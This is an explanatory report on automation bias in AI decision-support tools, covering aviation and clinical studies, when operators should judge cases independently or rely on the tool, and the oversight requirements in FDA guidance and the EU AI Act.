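# Designing AI decision tools that make people think when it matters and let them rely on the tool when it does not

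## What independent judgment and acceptable dependence mean

An AI decision tool gives advice to an operator, the person who makes or approves the decision. Hospitals use such tools to warn doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, lenders use them to score applicants, and airline pilots use them in the cockpit. The advice can be a classification, a recommendation or a proposed action, which the operator accepts or rejects. Good tools are right most of the time, so operators get used to following them and usually benefit. But this habit can lead operators to accept errors they could have noticed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Much of the early research on it was in aviation.

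### The engine-fire study

Twenty-four airline pilots flew a simulator in two-person crews at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1990. Just after take-off from San Francisco, the simulated aircraft hit birds. An engine-fire warning lit up for nine seconds, and both engines lost power. The right engine was in much worse condition, so shutting down the left one was a mistake. Four crews worked from a paper checklist, and four had an electronic checklist on which a pilot touched each item to confirm it. The last four had an automatic version, which sensed about 70% of the items and left the rest to the crew.

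In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), one of the four crews using a paper checklist shut down the left engine, compared with two of the four using a manual electronic checklist and three of the four using an automatic one. The crews also discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automatic. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that encouraging crews to rely on the checklist's picture of the aircraft instead of the aircraft's systems discourages them from gathering information.

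The study has since become a standard example of automation bias, which it illustrates well, but it is weak evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of pilots followed a faulty automated checklist, while 25% made the same error with a traditional one. Those percentages are correct, but they represent three of four crews and one of four. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, re-examined the same flights and noted that nobody had run a rigorous statistical test on the engine decisions. As a rough test, suppose four of the eight crews would have erred with either checklist. Assigning the crews at random would then put at least three of those four in the automatic group about one time in four. Segal adds that one of the three crews restarted the engine at once and that every crew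 landed safely. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit gave the automatic group the highest marks overall, though no second rater confirmed them.

An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a tool's wrong advice, for example by shutting down the wrong engine on a false cue. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot sounds no alert, although the altimeter reading clearly differs from the altitude in the flight plan.

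*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several experiments, gives firmer evidence for both errors. In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer, tracking a target, watching gauges and reporting their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Skitka's team told them that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions on another six.

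Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid introduced errors that were rare without it, but aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for unaided students.

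In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did a "Verify" prompt next to each instruction or training that told students they must verify. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but errors of omission did not change.

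### Why operators follow wrong advice

People who follow an aid even when it contradicts gauges they know to be accurate may be saving mental effort, since relying on a machine that is usually right is easier than checking. The alternative explanation is excess trust, where people believe the aid can do more than it can. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human assistant.

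Neither explanation fully fits Skitka's students. They guessed that their aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, which is hard to reconcile with excess trust. But the students who made more errors tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and relieved them of responsibility for the task.

The two explanations differ in what the operator does with contrary evidence. An operator who is saving effort never looks at it, while one who trusts the tool too much may look, see the conflict and still side with the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. They regard weak bias, in which the operator does not consult the contrary evidence, as a kind of negligence. They regard strong bias, in which the operator has taken in the evidence and defers anyway, as a surrender of judgment to the tool.

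Weak bias is the easier of the two to document. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. On the simpler cases, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Skitka's team tested directly for strong bias by making the contrary evidence obvious. Seventy students read that they were flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the two sources 18 times and was told each time how reliable both were. On a scale from +1 (always follow the computer) to −1 (always follow the gauges), the average was 0.01. The students followed whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear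 plant also gave averages close to zero, although there people leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. Skitka interpreted these results as a sign that people who make such errors have mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence. That interpretation is reasonable, but choosing on paper with the odds provided is very different from making decisions in a cockpit.

Jovchevski and colleagues still hold that strong bias is real. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert dropped an independent assessment in favour of the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

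Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that a pathologist who feels unsure and defers to a tool with a good record may be acting rationally, and that the experiment did not control for confidence. They answer that trust is well placed when it matches what the tool can do, however unsure the operator feels. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The AI scorer labels the applicant high-risk. The officer defers because the scorer is usually right, despite knowing that its training data contained too few gig workers, which is a specific reason to distrust it on this applicant.

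The loan officer is a convincing case of strong bias, but the pathology figures are less convincing. Even sensible deference to an imperfect tool will sometimes make things worse, and the 38 to 29 split could also be chance, since 67 coin tosses come out at least that uneven about one time in three. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence. Players studied a partner's past choices, formed their own view, and then received advice on whether to cooperate. Of those who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice had no significant effect when labelled as an expert's, so the AI label swayed many players even after they had weighed the evidence themselves.

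A designer needs to know which kind of bias is affecting an operator. Operators who have not looked at the gauges need a prompt to look, but those who have looked and still deferred to the tool need a reason to doubt it in this case, which looking at the same gauges again will not provide.

Some cases only resemble automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count deference as automation bias only when someone trained for the role, making a full effort, could recognise the contrary evidence as contradictory. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction when no instrument shows the error is not biased, and neither is an analyst whose workload leaves no time to look for one. Some operators also defer to protect themselves, and a better screen will not change that incentive. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred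 to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision.

### When following is acceptable

An operator has cognitive autonomy when they can form and defend a judgment from the evidence, not only from the tool's answer, and do so in the case at hand. A radiologist who could have read the scan but only glanced at the AI's label did not exercise cognitive autonomy. Operators can agree with the tool without losing autonomy, provided they could explain the decision without citing the tool.

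Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, use a broader concept, the capacity for self-governed action within a domain of skill, which includes the operator's values as well as competence. They point out that a person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it in all others, and that some losses do no harm. For example, a programmer who gets worse at writing code unaided may have little to regret if they write better code with an assistant than they used to write alone. They worry much more about losses in decision-making and in control over one's own values.

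Acceptable dependence means following the tool without checking the case when its record on such cases, the consequences of its errors and the other safeguards justify doing so. Jovchevski and colleagues worry about deference but accept that it can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time.

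Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* why depending on a pocket calculator causes so little concern: the device is highly reliable, the skill it replaces is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. A shopkeeper who charges the total on the display is behaving sensibly. But if the display shows 4,000 for three loaves of bread, charging that amount is foolish, because the shopkeeper can see that something has gone wrong, most likely a mistyped key.

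When a pilot flying through cloud follows a navigation instruction from the flight computer, hundreds of lives depend on it, and the pilot cannot check it by looking out of the window. Following the instruction is still acceptable if the system has an excellent record and the other instruments are consistent with it. If the altimeter reading conflicts with the instruction, following it is automation bias. High stakes alone therefore do not rule out dependence, but they raise the standard that the system's record and safeguards must meet. Some decisions also require a person who can answer for them.

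The phrase "on such cases" matters because a tool's accuracy can vary from one kind of case to another. The loan officer's scorer had a good overall record, but that record didn't show how accurate it was for applicants its training data barely covered. A buyer who asks a vendor only for an overall accuracy figure will not learn about this weakness.

### The four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

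| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The table also covers cases where the tool gives no alert, if we treat the lack of an alert as advice that nothing needs doing. An error of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, is then overreliance on wrong advice.

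Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance and underreliance, which are behaviors, from trust, which is an attitude. An operator may distrust a tool but follow it to save time, or trust it and check anyway. An instance of overreliance also doesn't necessarily mean that the operator's policy of depending on the tool is bad. Following a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 may be entirely justified, even though the operator will overrely on it about once in every 1,000 cases, when it is wrong. Whether dependence is acceptable depends on the whole run of cases and on what the operator could have known in the case at hand.

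Making operators generally more suspicious, to counter overreliance, can lower their accuracy. In yes-or-no decisions, rejecting advice raises the score only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 90. An operator who accepts everything gets 90 right. If warnings lead the operator to reject 20 pieces of advice at random, about 18 of those will have been right and two wrong, so the score drops to about 74. An operator skilled enough to catch eight of the ten wrong answers, but who also rejects 12 right ones, scores 86, which is still worse than accepting everything.

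This sum counts all errors equally, but some are usually more serious than others. A hospital may accept several needless biopsies to avoid one missed cancer. The designer should choose that trade openly, rather than get it by accident because an operator has grown wary. Better discrimination, the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong, helps however the errors are weighted. Testers calculate separate rates from the four outcomes to distinguish better discrimination from accepting advice less often.

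Underreliance does harm. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount or avoid it, even when it has been shown to outperform human judgment. They called this algorithm aversion. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may reject good advice because they overrate their own ability or cannot see how the tool reached its answer. In Skitka's first experiment, people without the aid gave about five fewer correct responses in every 100. Yet Jovchevski and colleagues observe that studies that attribute automation bias to excess trust almost never mention the opposite problem.

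### Fast and slow thinking

Many proposals for better tools rest on dual-process theory, which holds that people think in a fast, heuristic way and a slow, analytic way. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) follows the psychologist Ken Hammond in treating the two as ends of a continuum. Analysis proceeds by conscious steps that a person could defend, while intuition reaches an answer without them. Pilots move back and forth between the two, judging the weather by intuition from the clouds ahead and shifting towards analysis to read a printed forecast. An experienced pilot can see from the view outside when to begin a descent, whereas a novice has to calculate, so fast thinking is not a defect in itself.

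Mosier argues that electronic displays, by contrast, call for analysis, because the meaning of a figure can depend on the system's mode, and a wrong figure may not look wrong. One example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. According to the account Mosier quotes, the pilots probably intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which a setting of "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport.

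Using a tool well therefore means knowing when to switch from fast, routine use to slower, more careful thought. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most tools help with this because their users can recognise when they fail. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and radiologists learn the known ways in which an MRI scan goes wrong, such as when a patient fails to hold their breath. AI systems seldom give such signs, and they can attach high confidence to wildly wrong answers. Without them, the operator tends to stay in the fast mode and follows the system's advice too much or too little.

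Designers can try to prompt the change with friction, which is effort or delay deliberately added to a tool to make the operator think. Adding friction to every case would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. Friction may well get a hurried operator to look at the gauges, but it is less clear how it would help the loan officer, who had already looked.

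## Choosing which decisions need the operator's own judgment

A designer who cannot make operators stop and think about every case has to choose, for each kind of decision, whether to require it. One hospital system may adjust insulin doses, flag suspicious nodules and rank patients for the last intensive-care bed, and a doctor who can safely follow it on insulin may need to think hard about who gets the bed. The choice depends mostly on five questions: whether the operator or the tool is more accurate on this kind of case, whether the operator has evidence the tool lacks, how bad and how reversible an error would be, whether someone must be accountable for the decision, and whether the decision depends on facts or on values.

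### Who is more accurate

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These differences are measured as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation (the spread of the scores) so that results from different tasks can be averaged together.

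Within that average, the combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people alone did better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI alone did better. One team used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

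Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.20 without the outlying experiments). The second comparison rests on far fewer experiments, because only 54 of the 451 measured the AI alone. For the same reason, most studies that vendors cite to show that a tool "helps" cannot show buyers whether the operator's involvement helps too.

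Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when it does. Suppose the final answer stands whenever operator and tool agree. The pair's accuracy then differs from the tool's only through overrides:

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the tool = share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

A pair can therefore beat a more accurate tool only if more than half of the operator's overrides are right. Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The last column below gives the share of overrides that were right, calculated from their counts.

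| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final answer | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
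| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors working with an AI were more accurate than either alone in all three studies where the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI alone was more accurate. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how real products perform.

In the four failures, doctors lost accuracy mainly by relying on the tool too little. In the bleeding study, they stuck to a wrong answer against right advice 649 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 75 times. The other three failures show the same imbalance. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool makes doctors less willing to correct it, but their counts mostly show the opposite problem.

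### The case against asking

All seven studies made the doctor answer first, which is a common way to get independent judgment. In the bleeding study, the doctors' final answers were wrong about 56 more times per 1,000 than the AI's. When lives depend on such answers, requiring doctors to always think independently can cause deaths.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make this objection in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and they think doctors who correct a superior tool are likely to make care worse. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of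 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Both results compare AI with doctors, but neither tests what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answers. For that, the essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated encounters, and that a few recent studies still find doctors matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, also have money at stake. Neal runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

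The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That may be a fair guess about what patients want, but it does not rebut the accuracy figures. A designer should accept the objection to requiring a doctor's judgment for any class of case where the tool has proved better on real patients and the doctor has nothing to add.

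### What the operator knows that the tool does not

A doctor may be able to improve an algorithm's predictions even if the algorithm is more accurate on average. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) examines whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm feasible in a given setting. It may do so when the person has information the algorithm lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week. An observer who knows that the man broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction.

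A hospital can use its own records to check whether its doctors use information the tool misses. They do if, among patients the tool scored the same, the ratings doctors made without the tool still distinguish those who turned out to be ill from those who did not.

Evidence that contradicts the tool's advice may already be in the data the tool used. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose tool classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees spiky edges on the nodule and knows the patient has smoked heavily, both recognised warning signs. The edges are in the scan the tool has already analysed, so they may add little. The smoking history adds more if the tool reads only images. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this overlap in information as one of two things that determine whether the person, the AI or the assisted person should decide.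 The other is correlation neglect, the mistake of counting two opinions as independent when they rest on the same data. A radiologist who agrees with the tool about the same scan may therefore overestimate how much that agreement confirms the diagnosis.

According to *The Value of Context* (2024), bringing up unusual circumstances has little expected value when many of them could matter and nobody knows how they affect the outcome. By that reasoning, a doctor's sense that "this patient is different" deserves weight mainly when the doctor can name the difference and say whether it makes the diagnosis more or less likely.

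The operator's advantage over the tool may not last. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, disputes Emanuel's essay because it neglects what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. But he agrees that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a task that many doctors until recently expected to remain theirs. When a hospital connects its tool to more of the patient's record, it should reassess what information its doctors have that the tool lacks.

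### How bad an error is, and whether anyone can undo it

High stakes raise the standard a tool must meet, but once it has proved more accurate than the operator, the risk of a fatal error is a reason to follow it. Reversibility matters more directly, because it determines whether someone can catch and correct an error later. If a tool wrongly changes an insulin dose by a small step, the next blood-sugar readings will usually show the error, and the next dose can correct it. If a tool wrongly recommends removing a thyroid, the surgeon cannot put it back. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, accept high automation with little human involvement where stakes are low or time is short. They object when designers mean to support the operator's analysis but unintentionally replace it.

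A designer cannot make a tool safe by asking for independent judgment on every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for the person: approving each decision, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, or setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. Reviewing overall performance works at high volume but catches harm to individuals late. The book recommends keeping case-by-case approval for decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people. Each decision added to that list leaves the operator less attention for the others.

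### Who must answer for the decision

Patients who lose a healthy organ are entitled to an explanation from someone, and some laws require a person to be responsible for the decision, however accurate the tool is. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome remain clinicians' responsibilities no matter how good AI becomes at diagnosis.

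Putting a doctor's name on the decision does not achieve this. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, knowing that the algorithm may be right. The paper concludes that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. A hospital that wants its doctors to answer for such decisions has to give them time to make them, and it should not demand a written defence only from those who disagree with the tool.

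Jovchevski and colleagues give a philosophical argument for why answerability requires independent judgment. It has four steps:

1. When a decision could gravely harm someone, we keep a person involved so that the one affected receives genuine moral concern.
2. Showing that concern includes being able to justify the decision by first-order reasons, meaning facts about this case that bear on whether the action is right.
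3. An operator who defers despite seeing evidence against the advice can offer only a second-order reason, that the tool is usually right.
4. That operator therefore fails in the duty, even while formally in the loop.

They even think an error made this way is more morally troubling than the same error made by a system that people had openly delegated the decision to.

The third step is the one open to dispute. A tool's record on nodules like this one is surely some reason to believe it, and most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis than one their doctor reached independently. Jovchevski and colleagues partly agree, since they do not condemn all deference. Their argument is convincing when the operator has specific evidence against the tool's output, but even then the operator only has to address that evidence. The radiologist could accept the "benign" label and still meet the duty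 by pointing out that earlier scans show the same nodule, unchanged for years.

### Whether deferring undermines autonomy

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deferring to the tool against one's own evidence harms the operator's autonomy. On one common view, people act autonomously only if the beliefs guiding the action do not plainly contradict each other. The radiologist believes that the nodule is probably not benign and that such nodules need follow-up, yet discharges the patient because the tool has more authority. This goes against the radiologist's own belief about what to do, so on this view the radiologist is not acting autonomously.

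This works only for operators who are confident in their own view, as Jovchevski and colleagues admit. An unsure radiologist who trusts the tool more than themselves and acts on that trust is being consistent. Even a confident one might reply that the advice changed their mind, as a second opinion from a better colleague would.

Another version of this argument applies to an operator who is unsure. A person holds a belief autonomously only if they can revise it when evidence counts against it. Trust in a tool rests on beliefs about how often it has been right, so evidence that it is wrong should weaken that trust. If an operator's trust never changes despite such evidence, we have reason to doubt that they hold it autonomously.

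One objection is that trusting a better judge can itself be an autonomous choice. An operator may think the tool is wrong today and still reasonably believe that it is more reliable overall, since any imperfect tool will sometimes err. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a single error need not change the operator's trust, but repeated errors must. Once enough counter-evidence has accumulated, an operator who keeps deferring with undiminished trust is probably no longer exercising the capacity to revise beliefs.

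They do not say where the threshold lies, but simple probability gives an idea. A tool that is right 95% of the time will make at least one error in 20 cases about two times in three, so one error is no reason to trust it less. It will make five or more errors in 20 cases only about one time in 400, so an operator who sees five and trusts the tool as much as before is ignoring strong evidence. Operators can count errors only if they learn how cases turned out, so the designer needs to tell them. A radiologist, for example, cannot count the tool's errors without hearing what became of discharged patients.

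Jovchevski and colleagues also partly blame institutions. People tend to regard a tool's outputs as objective, and organisations often discourage disagreement by requiring extensive justification for it. Under this pressure, operators may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. This explanation fits Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist well, and fixing the problem is more the hospital's job than the doctor's.

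### Which losses of autonomy matter, and where values come in

Some losses of autonomy are not worth preventing. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy within a domain into competence, the ability to make informed judgments, and authenticity, the capacity to form values that are genuinely one's own. People can reasonably give up some competence at a task if doing so serves their larger goals, as the programmer with a coding assistant does. Buijsman and colleagues make an exception for learners. Someone who has never learned to program will struggle to judge whether generated code works, so a skill can be worth learning even if a tool will later do most of the work.

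Buijsman and colleagues state only as a belief that losing control over one's values is worse than losing a skill such as coding. A good reason to agree is that a change in values is harder to notice. Operators can discover a lost skill by trying the task without the tool, but after their values change, they judge by the new ones. For example, a tool might rank patients for discharge by the bed-days each would save. A planner who follows it for years may come to see empty beds as the goal and give less thought to patients who have nobody at home.

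A designer can tell facts from values by asking whether more data could settle a disagreement. A biopsy can usually settle whether a nodule is cancerous, but whether an 85-year-old should accept a one-in-ten risk of dying in surgery for the chance of a longer life depends on what that person wants. Even if a tool predicts the risk better than any surgeon, it should not make that choice. The surgeon's own values do not settle it either, so independent judgment here includes asking the patient.

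Many decisions can be split so that the tool estimates the risk and people decide how much weight to give it. There is some evidence for dividing work this way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different sub-tasks, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. They warn that this comparison is exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the better results. Buijsman and colleagues also prefer giving people separate, complementary work to having them correct the tool.

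### Three decisions in one hospital

It makes sense to ask about values and answerability first, because accuracy figures can't settle those questions. Accuracy and the operator's extra evidence then show whether a person's judgment would improve the result. The severity and reversibility of errors show how much proof to demand. The table applies these tests to three decisions in an imaginary hospital.

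| | Adjusting insulin in small steps for a stable outpatient | Deciding whether to biopsy a thyroid nodule the tool flags | Choosing between surgery and comfort care for a frail cancer patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts or values?** | Facts, once doctor and patient have set a target | Mostly facts | Values |
| **Who must answer?** | The clinic, for the whole programme | The doctor, to the patient | The doctor, to the patient |
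| **Who is more accurate?** | The tool, if a local trial confirms it | Unknown until the hospital measures both | The tool, perhaps, on survival; the choice itself has no accuracy score |
| **Evidence the tool lacks?** | Occasionally, such as illness or missed meals | Often, such as the examination and earlier scans | Yes, what the patient wants |
| **How bad is an error?** | Usually small and soon visible, but a large overdose is dangerous | A missed cancer can grow; a needless biopsy does less harm | Grave, and surgery is irreversible |
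| **Result** | Follow the tool within dose limits; staff handle exceptions | The doctor judges independently | Doctor and patient decide; the tool only estimates risks |

The biopsy decision is the least settled of the three. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when a physical experiment should settle a disagreement between a person and an AI. When a doctor and the tool disagree about a nodule, a repeat ultrasound a few months later could serve that purpose. The hospital should also record every override and its outcome. If most overrides are wrong, and the doctors' examinations add no useful information beyond the tool's score, the hospital should stop asking for independent judgment on every flag and ask for it only when the patient's history is not available to the tool.

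## What laws and official guidance require

The law limits a hospital's freedom to have doctors follow a tool without checking each case, even if the hospital's own records support doing so. A US company that designs clinical software for doctors to follow without checking generally has to treat it as a medical device. An EU company selling a high-risk system will have to make human oversight possible, however accurate the system is. Governments have also addressed automation bias in a declaration on military AI and in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

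### The US test for clinical software

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, explains the exclusion in guidance for manufacturers, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software's intended purpose must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments or sensors.
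2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

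The fourth criterion is a condition that makers must meet for an exemption, not a duty on doctors. Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, which the maker can still sell if it meets FDA's requirements for devices. Roughly, a maker either gives doctors the means to check the advice or accepts FDA's oversight of the tool. Some makers don't have this choice. A tool that reads ultrasound images of thyroid nodules fails the first criterion, however well the maker explains its output, and software that advises patients directly is also a device.

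FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling doctors what the tool is for, which inputs it uses, how it was built and validated, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one of FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have time to think. It still fails the criterion because doctors can't see which inputs it considered, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

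The criterion concerns what doctors are able to review and does not require a maker to show that they review it. FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would show that a tool meets the criterion. The official also said that a tool built on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

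### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The revision changed how FDA treats single recommendations, automation bias and urgent decisions.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as potentially "non-device", but FDA states that it still fails the third criterion. The distinction matters to makers because FDA can change its enforcement policy without a change in the law.

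The new policy also removes something that made doctors think, because a doctor given one diagnosis can accept it without having to choose among three. Adding two implausible diagnoses would hardly help, so the policy is reasonable, but it makes the information required by the fourth criterion more important.

FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. In 2022, according to Crowell's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA considered the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the third. It now considers urgency only under the fourth, and the 29 January correction deleted references to urgency that FDA had left in the wrong place. FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore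 fails the fourth criterion. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar data, but it does intend to enforce them for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. However, FDA said at the March briefing that some software warning of harm within 24 hours could still pass.

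Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but the wider evidence for automation bias is much stronger and includes Lyell's experiment with medical students. The claim that urgency makes automation bias worse needs more support.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not. The statutory criteria do not mention automation bias or urgency, and the guidance is not binding. FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual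 for changes of this size.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people overseeing a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
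- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider would not breach this list's requirements if an overseer could do all five things but approved every output without reading it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out.

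Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. Teaching Skitka's students about both kinds of error reduced only errors of commission. Providers therefore have little reason to expect that a warning or a short course will help overseers notice problems the system misses.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the legal division of responsibility between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a lender that gives its staff 30 seconds per application can make a carefully designed screen ineffective, and the provider may never find out.

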